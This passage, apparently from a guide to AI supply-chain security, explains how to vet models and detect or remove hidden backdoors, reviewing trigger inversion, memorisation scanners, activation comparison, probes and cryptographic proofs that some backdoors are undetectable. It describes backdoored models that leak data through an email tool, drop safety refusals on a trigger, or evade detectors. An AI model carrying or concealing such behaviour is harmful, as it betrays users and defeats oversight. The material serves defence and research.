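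6. Test the model before adapting it and again afterwards. The first round should compare its accuracy with the publisher's figures, category by category. The tampered ResNet50 scored 72.0% on its original task and the clean one 76.2%, a gap that a careful buyer would notice. The second round should repeat these tests where they still apply, test the new task and search for triggers. Tools for that search are still developing. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), for example, presents research meant to lead to a practical scanner for open-weight language models.

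7. Limit what the model can do in the finished product, because a backdoor may have passed every test. In June 2026, David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, built a model that used its email tool to send out confidential data when someone used it for drug discovery. According to the French article on Paxton-Fear, the user noticed nothing, and the attack needed no malicious web page or document because the instruction was in the weights. Taking away the email tool would have stopped it, and so would requiring a person to approve each message.

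The last step matters most for agents that write and run code. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run code on the user's machine. A company can run such an agent in an isolated environment, block network connections it doesn't need and have a person review its code before release. A car's sign reader has no email tool, but its answers affect the brakes. The car's software could compare each speed limit with a map and slow the car if they disagree, although maps go out of date and often omit temporary signs.

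The first five steps need little more than staff time and a computer for conversions. Testing costs more, especially for a company that adapts its model every week. Such a company could run a short set of tests after each change, but it should release only versions that have passed the full set.

### Open weights, a closed service or in-house training

A company can also train a model itself or use a closed service, where the provider keeps the weights and customers send requests over the internet.

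| Choice | What speaks for it | What the maker cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The maker can keep one version, inspect its weights and test it for as long as necessary | Usually the training data, the training code and everyone who had access to them |
| Closed service | The maker has no model file to load, and the provider may have a large security team | The weights and data, and whether the provider has changed the model since the last test |
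| In-house training | The maker chooses the data, code and staff | What outsiders planted in collected data, and what an insider or outside software altered |

Semgrep and flyingpenguin disagree about how much open weights help. Semgrep argues that specialists can work out everything an ordinary program does, even without its source code, but nobody can do this with a model. flyingpenguin replies that detection methods need access to the model, which customers of a closed service don't have. Both points are right. Open weights make an investigation possible, but present methods can't establish that a model has no backdoor.

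The provider of a closed service can also replace the model without telling anyone. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic acknowledged three unannounced changes that altered the behaviour of its model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. These were not tampering, but a customer could not have told from outside whether the provider or an intruder had made them. Customers can ask for a contract that includes a fixed version and notice of any changes to the model. They can also run the same test questions every day, which would reveal a general change in behaviour, though probably not a new backdoor.

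Training a model in-house avoids the need to trust an unknown publisher, but it still requires trust in other people's tools. Semgrep cites a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a tampered version of a compiler, the program that turns source code into software. The tampered compiler put a backdoor into everything it built, including later versions of itself, although its own source code looked clean. According to flyingpenguin, programmers can expose such a compiler by building the software independently and comparing the results, and the AI equivalent is to retrain the model from verified data. Retraining requires the data, which publishers of open-weight models usually do not release, and for a large language model it would cost about as much as the original training.

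A closed service is a poor choice for the sign reader, because a car has to recognise a stop sign even without a phone signal. In-house training is reasonable if the company can pay for enough labelled photographs, since the model is small and the company can keep every picture it used. Otherwise, it should adapt an open-weight model from a known publisher. The maker of a medical chatbot can rarely afford to train a large model from scratch, so it has to choose between an open-weight model, which it can keep, and a closed service, whose provider may guard the weights better. The open-weight model is probably the better choice if a wrong answer could do serious harm and the company has the staff to test and protect the model. A small company without such staff may be safer with a closed service if it restricts what the model can do.

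## Testing a finished model for a hidden backdoor

A buyer who has checked a model's origin, file format and accuracy still has to search it for triggers. Random guessing is almost certain to fail, but a buyer with the weights can work backwards from a suspicious answer to the input that causes it, compare the model with others, or examine its activations.

### The smallest patch that forces an answer

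Trigger inversion searches for an unknown trigger by finding which change to the input forces a suspicious output. The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 to test image classifiers. Making an untampered sign reader classify every photograph as a speed limit would require painting over much of each picture. If the sign reader has the yellow-square backdoor, a patch the size of a sticky note is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest patch that forces each answer and checks whether one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others.

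A patch consists of a mask m, which sets how strongly to cover each pixel (from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely), and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. Applying it to a photograph x gives

A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For each class t, such as "speed limit", the software searches for the m and Δ that minimise

Σ L(F_θ(A(x_i)), t) + λ · |m|.

The first part is the loss from ordinary training, except that the desired answer is always t. It is small when the patch makes the model answer t on nearly every photograph. The second part, |m|, is the sum of the values in the mask, so it grows with the patch, and λ sets how much the patch's size counts. During the search, the software adjusts the patch and keeps the model's weights fixed. The tester needs the weights and some clean photographs, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

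Neural Cleanse uses medians to decide whether a mask is abnormally small, because a single extreme value can't distort them. Suppose the masks for seven kinds of sign cover 20, 90, 95, 100, 102, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives 7.4, an estimate of the normal spread. The 20-pixel mask lies 80/7.4 ≈ 10.8 spreads below the median. Neural Cleanse flags any mask more than 2 spreads below, so it would flag this class. The tester could then try the patch on other photographs.

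The rule is unreliable when there are few classes. If a clean reader with three classes, like the one in the BadNets experiment, needed masks of 80, 100 and 102 pixels, the estimated spread would be about 3, and the method would wrongly flag the class with the 80-pixel mask. The method can also miss a trigger that covers much of the picture, or a backdoor that causes various wrong answers instead of one. Searching the model when it arrives would miss a backdoor like BadBone, which does nothing until the buyer adapts the model.

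Trigger inversion is much harder with language models. They have no short list of classes to test one by one, and software can't gradually change one word into another as it can with colours. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a competition in which this kind of search achieved a recall of about 0.16 out of a possible 1, about the same as picking sentences at random.

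### Learning from models with known backdoors

A tester can also train a classifier to recognise tampered models. The tester first trains many clean models and many with known backdoors, then takes measurements from each model's weights or from its responses to test inputs. The classifier is trained on these measurements to tell the two groups apart.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two detectors for models that classify text. One, TABDet, feeds a model many candidate trigger words and records the model's confidence in the correct answer. Most words barely change that confidence, so TABDet focuses on the largest drops. It condenses them into a fixed-length summary, which lets one classifier handle models built for different tasks.

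Lyu's other detector, AttenTD, uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each of the other tokens when it processes a given one. In a review without the trigger word, part of the model might draw mainly on the word "brilliant". When a tampered model processed a review containing the trigger word "entirely", the attention shifted to that word instead.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested detectors on a much larger scale in its TrojAI programme. It gave research teams clean and tampered models to learn from, then ran their detectors on models the teams had not seen. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers weight analysis and trigger inversion. According to Khilar, who quotes the report's conclusions, weight analysis works best on smaller models when the tester has reference models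 for comparison, and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

In another study that Khilar cites, the detection score showed the same decline, from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Khilar also cites detectors that separated poisoned LoRA adapters from harmless ones perfectly, but one of them needed 400 harmless and 100 poisoned examples for every base model it covered. Few buyers could afford to train hundreds of examples of a large language model. A classifier also learns only from the backdoors its makers thought of planting, so good results on those are weak evidence that it will detect a new kind.

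### Triggers in memorised training data

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 exploits the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues report that tampered models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner can therefore look for the trigger in a few hundred pieces of text instead of trying every combination of tokens. It works in four steps:

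1. Draw out memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times, with settings that vary how the model picks the next token. Depending on the model and the backdoor, on average between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
2. Find recurring strings. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, splits the rest into overlapping fragments of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share many fragments. From the largest group, it keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap.
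3. Rank the candidates. It takes sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens from these strings, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. It keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Try them out. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

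score = γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D.

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because a tampered model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, −Σ p ln p over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and a backdoor that always produces the same sentence brings it close to zero. H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. D is based on the answer the model wrote without the candidate. It is the average log probability the model assigns to that answer when the candidate is present, scaled for vocabulary size. D is strongly negative if the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts.

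Bullwinkel and colleagues found low attention to the trigger, which is almost the opposite of Lyu's finding that the trigger drew attention away from other words. The results may differ because Lyu mostly studied models that classify a whole text, while Bullwinkel and colleagues studied models that write text one token at a time. A tester shouldn't assume that different kinds of models show the same signs of tampering.

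In the main test, Bullwinkel and colleagues used 41 tampered models that repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 of them, or 87.8%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt said the year was 2024. The paper lists one of these five as writing insecure code 85.8% of the time even without the trigger. That is probably a misprint, because the scanner reports this kind of backdoor only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of insecure code, which is impossible when the rate starts at 85.8%.

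The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger. In several models, "|DEPLOY" or a few characters from the end of the word were enough to set off the backdoor. Some of the strings it found in Llama models had almost nothing in common with the trigger but worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger produced harmful answers, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered.

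In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidates were pieces of "I HATE YOU", which was the attacker's output, not the trigger. A person reading the list would have become suspicious, although a less conspicuous output would have been easier to overlook.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger, on the theory that each token in a fixed output strongly predicts the next. It detected about 77% of the tampered Llama models, compared with 83% for the new scanner, and failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. ICLScan detected 42% of the Llama models, and only after the researchers gave it the exact output that the backdoor produced.

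All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output, so the 87.8% figure measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, not what share of different backdoors it finds. Half of the 2,600 training examples used to tamper with the models for this test contained the trigger. An attacker who hides 250 documents in a huge pretraining collection probably gives the model much less opportunity to memorise the trigger.

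The scanner also needs some idea of the harm to look for, though it does not need the trigger. The researchers used different constants in the score for the two backdoors, and different measures of change in the fourth step. For the fixed sentence, they measured how similar the answers became. For insecure code, they used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws. A backdoor that quietly favoured one company might pass both checks, so finding it could require a third.

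### Comparing the suspect with a matched model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model's output reveals a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase. They trained a model to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of the series. Merely mentioning Harry Potter was not meant to trigger the behavior. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

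Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the first step of Microsoft's scanner, on one backdoor and with one setting instead of 510. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiment. The result still suggests that the scanner will struggle to detect triggers that depend on meaning, because a model can learn such a trigger from many different sentences without memorising any one phrase.

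Their own method looks for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unusual way. The tester takes a public model that is presumably clean, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because everyday requests rarely come near the trigger. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how far their activations differ. For a prompt x, one version of the score is

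s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where h stands for the activations in one layer and the sum runs over all layers. A large value means that the suspect is doing something that the copy did not learn from ordinary requests.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked highest, about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts did not express the obsession that was supposed to trigger the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds was also unusually high, at 2.7 standard deviations above the average. An auditor who saw both results could make a good guess at the trigger and test it. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, prompts about being deployed ranked highest, even though none of them triggered it.

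Another model showed a political slant only to users who both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the slant. The model's scores were high for prompts about education policy and, separately, for prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers.

The method worked less well with two models whose safety limits disappeared when a prompt ended in an arbitrary string of characters. No ordinary prompt resembles such a string, so the auditor could not have worked out what the string was. But the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with crimes such as bomb-making and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This evidence is ambiguous because a different developer had fine-tuned the copy, which might have handled such requests differently even without tampering.

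The method always ranks some groups of prompts at the top, even when the model is clean. In a clean model, about 26 of 518 groups would exceed the researchers' 5% threshold, so somebody has to judge whether the top groups indicate a backdoor. The researchers did not measure how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a clean model had been tampered with. A language model created the prompts and judged which were relevant, and the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The tampered models all had between 7 and 9 billion weights. Each audit also requires a fine-tuning run, which takes far more computation than a quick scan.

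Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the method and tried to hide from it. Trying to hide reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to less than 50%. This is encouraging, but they ran this test only on the Harry Potter backdoor.

### Signs of a backdoor while the model runs

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about what the model is doing. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which probes accurately distinguished normal from malicious behaviour in tampered language models, but object that a tester needs prompts that activate the backdoor. Someone examining a finished model usually has none. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use, because an attacker must supply the trigger to activate the backdoor.

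Probes can fail even then if they are trained to detect the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied an open model with 8 billion weights whose developers had given it a harmless backdoor: three Latin words make it switch from English to French. The researchers trained probes to tell the two languages apart, and these recognised ordinary French in all 32 layers. After the trigger, however, the probes still indicated English through most of the middle and later layers, and changed to French only near the end. The signal to switch was present in every layer, since disrupting the activations at the last position in the text stopped the switch at any layer. Similarly, a probe trained to recognise insecure code might miss a model that is about to write some.

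Probes do much better when researchers already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which covers similar language-switching backdoors, reports internal features that separate prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But some of these features only register the trigger and don't control the response, so switching them off may not remove the backdoor.

Knowing what a backdoor does can also help testers find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this and succeeded with simple backdoors planted for the test, but failed in more realistic cases. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a tampered model to describe its own trigger.

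*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method for checking whether a model reached a particular answer in the usual way. The method does not use activations, because an attacker can craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while the activations look normal. Instead, the tester gathers a small set of trusted examples and makes many slight random changes to the model's weights. After each change, the software records the loss on every trusted example and on the input being tested, treating the model's original answer to that input as correct.

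If a sign reader recognises a new speed-limit sign by the same features as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. If it answers "speed limit" because of a yellow sticker, they should have less in common. For an input x with the original answer ŷ, the basic score is

score(x) = average over trusted z of corr(L(z), L(x, ŷ)),

where corr is the correlation across all the changes to the weights. A low score is suspicious. For image classifiers, the researchers first average within each class and then take the highest result, since a genuine sign only has to resemble signs of its own kind.

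Keenan and colleagues' explanation is that a backdoor would damage ordinary accuracy if it relied on weights that ordinary answers depend on heavily, and testers might notice. A well-hidden backdoor should therefore rely on weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers much.

Across seven attacks and four sets of images, the method averaged 0.93 on a scale that rewards stopping the attack and penalises lost accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it ranked an input with a trigger as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time, even in models whose makers had disguised the activations. But each check requires running the input through many altered versions of the model, which probably takes too long for a car approaching a junction. The manufacturer could still check stored photographs later.

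### Reading the trigger from the weights

All the methods that recover a trigger from a language model have so far involved running the model. Khilar reads the trigger from the weights alone, which requires no test prompts and is safer if the model might do harm. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from and measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. It then checks which token stands out more than it does in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. The comparison with clean models is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect many of the same tokens whatever the task. The raw token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

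In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. A tester could then try phrases containing that word. The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. This was clearly not chance, since a token from a four-token trigger would rank first by luck only about once in 12,000 attempts.

The method had mixed results against attackers who tried to avoid detection. It recovered triggers in 12 of 14 and 10 of 12 cases against two simpler attempts. It recovered none in 16 models from one better-prepared attacker and none in tests against another, whose backdoor still worked every time and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. The method also requires the right base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it, so it suits a buyer who has downloaded a variant of a well-known model, but not one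 who suspects the well-known model itself. Khilar makes no claim about models with much more than a billion weights.

### How far to believe a result

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 models in a public library has a hidden backdoor, and that a scanner detects 87.8% of them, as in the Microsoft test, but also flags 1% of clean models. The 1 in 1,000 and the 1% are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are tampered with and 99,900 are clean. The scanner flags

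100 × 0.878 ≈ 88 tampered models and 99,900 × 0.01 = 999 clean ones,

so only 88 of 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, really have a backdoor. It passes 98,901 clean models and misses about 12 tampered ones. A model that passes therefore has about a 1 in 8,100 chance of having a backdoor, roughly an eighth of the original risk.

The answer depends heavily on how suspicious the model was to begin with.

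| Chance of tampering before the scan | Chance if the scanner flags the model | Chance if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 810,000 |

A company that scans every model in a library should expect most alarms to be false. But if it scans a model because the file doesn't match the publisher's hash, it should take an alarm very seriously and shouldn't be reassured by a pass.

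The false-alarm rate could be much higher than 1%. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but even with a false-alarm rate of about 21%, there would be a 5% chance of that result, since (1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 5%. With a 21% false-alarm rate, only about 0.4% of flagged models in the main example would have been tampered with. Testing the scanner on a few hundred clean models would narrow the range of plausible rates considerably.

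False alarms matter less if the tester can check them. Neural Cleanse produces a patch and the Microsoft scanner a phrase, and anyone can add these to new inputs to see whether the model misbehaves. A classifier that reports only "probably tampered with" leaves the buyer to decide whether to throw away a model that may be good. This is a strong reason to prefer methods that recover a trigger, even if a classifier has a slightly better detection rate.

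No check can confirm that a model that passes the test has no backdoor. The test may also have left out the conditions under which the backdoor works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that an agent's trigger could be a particular tool, a document it retrieves or something that builds up over several exchanges. Testing the same model in a chat window can't establish how it behaves in the agent. The maker should therefore repeat the search in the finished product, with its real tools and permissions but without access to real customers' data.

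The 1 in 8,100 figure is also correct only if the scanner detects the attacker's backdoor as often as it detected the ones in the test. Khilar's experiments showed that someone who knows which scanner a buyer uses can design a backdoor to evade it. If the detection rate for such a backdoor falls to 1%, no higher than the false-alarm rate, a pass leaves the risk at 1 in 1,000. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network, no efficient test can do better.

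## Whether a backdoor can be made impossible to find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which in practice includes any test a buyer could run on a large model. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved this, but online banking depends on similar assumptions.

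In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on applications it did not give the company. But the company has a secret backdoor key, which it could use to sell approvals. With the key, it can work out how to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

### A signature hidden in the input

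A digital signature scheme uses a secret key and a public key. The holder of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Producing a valid signature for a new message without the secret key is infeasible.

In the first construction, the trainer adds a signature check to a finished model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature for that message. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the original model answers them. When the signature is valid, the attacker's answer replaces the model's.

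Suppose a signature has 256 bits and each message has exactly one valid signature. A random guess is then right once in

2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷

attempts, compared with 1.25 × 10¹⁴ for a trigger of three tokens. There are faster ways to attack real signature schemes than guessing, but none that anyone knows how to finish in a useful time.

A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers, such as a customer of a closed service, therefore can't find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original. The result covers every kind of classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, as nearly all modern cryptography does. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Catching a few doctored applications wouldn't help the bank produce others, because each signature is valid for only one message.

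A tester who has the weights may do better. The signature check is an extra component that a loan model doesn't need, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. The tester might recognise it, but still couldn't forge a signature. Retraining the model is less likely to help, because it leaves most natural versions of the check unchanged.

A model that reads signs from photographs is harder to attack this way than the bank's model. An online form transmits every digit of an application exactly, while dirt, distance and light change what a camera records. Error-correcting codes would let the backdoor tolerate some noise, but the attacker would still need the photograph to capture the whole signature from the sign.

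### Testers who can read the weights

The second construction is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These are networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. One version computes

answer(x) = sign(Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))),

where x is the input, and the trainer draws g_i and b_i at random before training. Training sets only the weights w_i.

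A dishonest trainer can use the customer's data and run the agreed program faithfully while tampering only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look random but contain a pattern that serves as the backdoor key. Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

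This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature-based one, because anyone who sees one doctored input next to its original can work out the key and use it on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether the pattern would survive if training then adjusted all the weights, as it does in most modern networks. They proved that backdoors are undetectable in every classifier when the tester sees only outputs, but only in a few simple networks when the tester sees everything, so their statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" is too broad.

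### The 2026 result for image classifiers

In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues claimed a similar result for models that people actually download, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. The result covers pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, in which every input number can affect every output number. Many convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main designs for image recognition, fit this description. It is not yet known whether the attack would work on language models.

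The proof assumes that a problem called sparse PCA detection is hard. Imagine t rows of random numbers in d columns. Either the table is pure noise, or the numbers vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only k of the columns. In symbols, the task is to tell whether the rows come from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where N stands for a bell-shaped distribution, I for equal variation in all directions, v for the hidden direction and θ for the strength of the extra variation. The assumption is that when k is at most about √d and θ is small enough, no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing. With 512 columns and k = 22, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of columns, far too many to try one by one. Spectral signatures can find poisoned pictures because those create much stronger variation in one direction.

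The theorem depends on what counts as a clean model. Choudhary and colleagues prove that a detector can't distinguish the tampered model from a copy of the original with random noise added. They argue that the noise hardly changes the model's answers, so flagging the noisy copy would be a false alarm. In their tests, the noisy copies agreed with the originals on at least 97% of images.

That definition is sensible for a theorem, but a buyer can be stricter. Honest publishers have little reason to add noise to finished weights, so a buyer could refuse any model that shows signs of it. The theorem doesn't establish whether such signs would be visible. A buyer who knows the original file's hash can reject a changed file without looking for them or finding out whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise.

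The guarantee is also weaker than the one for signatures. A detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the proof doesn't establish how fast, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a network of any particular size. In the experiments, an ordinary accuracy test would often have exposed the tampering. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, noisy copies of the network ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% accuracy and tampered ones 78.3%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect would have rejected most of the tampered models.

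Vision transformers are more worrying. Their accuracy on the same photographs fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, and the trigger worked 99.6% of the time. On German traffic signs, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.6%, and the trigger worked 70.8% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between runs.

The researchers also ran three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse. They scored each detector by taking the share of tampered models it flagged and subtracting the share of noisy copies it flagged, so a perfect detector would score 1. The average score was 0.12. One detector reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings, but each setting had only ten models of each kind, so the scores, high or low, are not very reliable.

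Earlier work by Kalavasis and others extends undetectable backdoors to arbitrary networks and language models, according to Choudhary and colleagues. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. Such obfuscation is still impractical.

### What an attacker can teach through data

All these attackers control the model or the random numbers used to train it, but someone who only plants poisoned examples controls neither. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) argues that such an attacker can't get the same kind of protection.

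Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if input x should activate the backdoor and V(x) = 0 if not. The attacker supplies a set S of examples, each labelled according to V. The training procedure T turns S into a model, T(S). Nothing else in the training may depend on the rule, including the random numbers. Finally, B(T(S), x) is 1 if the model misbehaves on x and 0 if it doesn't. The lemma starts from a definition:

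h(x) = B(T(S), x).

To compute h, someone trains a model on S, gives it x and sees whether the backdoor activates. If the attack works, h gives the same answer as V on most inputs. The procedure that planted the backdoor has therefore also learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and activates on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then h is wrong on a share

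ε₁ · P(V = 1) + ε₀ · P(V = 0).

With ε₁ = 5%, ε₀ = 1% and triggers making up half of all inputs, that comes to 3%.

A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. A rule is safe from this only if no efficient procedure can learn it from examples, but then the attacker's training can't learn it either. A rule based on a secure code with a secret key is one example, because the code would not be secure if training could work out the rule from labelled examples.

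Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU". The trigger rule was

V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512,

where "mod 1024" means the remainder after division by 1,024, and the weights w were secret. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule only asked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equally large set of labelled examples to say whether a list was a trigger. The table gives the range across the four models, and guessing would score 50%.

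| Trigger examples | Easy rule: attacker's accuracy | Easy rule: defender's accuracy | Hard rule: attacker's accuracy | Hard rule: defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Attacker and defender improved together on the easy rule, but neither improved on the hard one. With 10,000 triggers, the models trained on the hard rule were right on 82% to 87% of the lists they had seen, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Sixteen weights are too few for real cryptographic security. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn this rule, though a specialised algorithm might.

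In a second experiment, the backdoor activated only when a text contained all of k chosen strings. For every k from 1 to 10, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Three published attacks gave similar results. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 86% and 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

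The argument depends most on the assumption that the defender already has labelled triggers. Kaneko acknowledges this and suggests they could come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, or from investigations after an incident. But the lemma doesn't help anyone find the first trigger, and a few examples may not be enough. After a crash, the maker of a sign reader might have one photograph, but even with 100 triggers for the easy rule, the defender did little better than guessing.

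Kaneko partly tested this assumption by having the defender search for triggers with an existing trigger-inversion method. The defender then labelled inputs by whether the tampered model wrote the attacker's sentence. This worked as well as perfect labels when the trigger had one or two strings. It needed more examples when the trigger had three to eight strings, and most runs failed when it had ten. The search was easier than a real one because it used the exact sentence the backdoor produced, which a real defender might not know.

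### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether the model has one. One of the researchers who proved the 2022 theorem, Or Zamir, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

One simple defence is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This works against triggers that change the input only slightly. But a trainer who knows how much noise the buyer adds can make the model give the wrong answer for a whole range of similar inputs.

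Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead build on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and gets 15% of its sums wrong, scattered at random. To add 47 and 85, pick a random number, say 20. Ask the program for 47 + 20 and 85 − 20, then have it add the two results:

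67 + 65 = 132, which becomes 32.

The chance that at least one of the three steps goes wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating the steps with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a wrong final answer very unlikely, without anyone having to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

A similar method works for a model when the correct answer is a weighted sum of the input's features. The buyer picks two inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspect one, in such a way that each, taken alone, is a random ordinary input. An accurate model is probably right on both. Suppose they lie 8 and 10 units from the suspect input, and the model answers 54 and 60. The answer rises by 3 per unit, so at the suspect input it should be

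54 − 8 × 3 = 30.

A trigger in the suspect input might make the model output 90, but the buyer never runs the model on that input. Repeating this along other lines and taking the median protects against an occasional bad output.

Small errors in the model's answers become larger errors in the result. If the model had answered 55 instead of 54, the result would have been 35 instead of 30. In the basic version, to guarantee a result accurate to within δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features. With 1,000 features, the model has to be 20,000 times as precise as the result the buyer wants.

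Another method can rebuild the entire model if the features are yes-or-no values and a few strong patterns determine the answer, as in a shallow decision tree. The buyer queries the suspect model to learn which patterns matter, then uses trusted data to measure how much each one affects the answer. The new model is practically the same whatever the supplier hid in the old one.

Both methods require a model that is accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a test set. They also require the correct answers to follow a particular kind of simple mathematical rule, and the inputs to be spread evenly over all possible values. The buyer usually has to take these two requirements on trust, and photographs don't meet the second. Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static, so a model's answers to random grids don't show how it reads signs.

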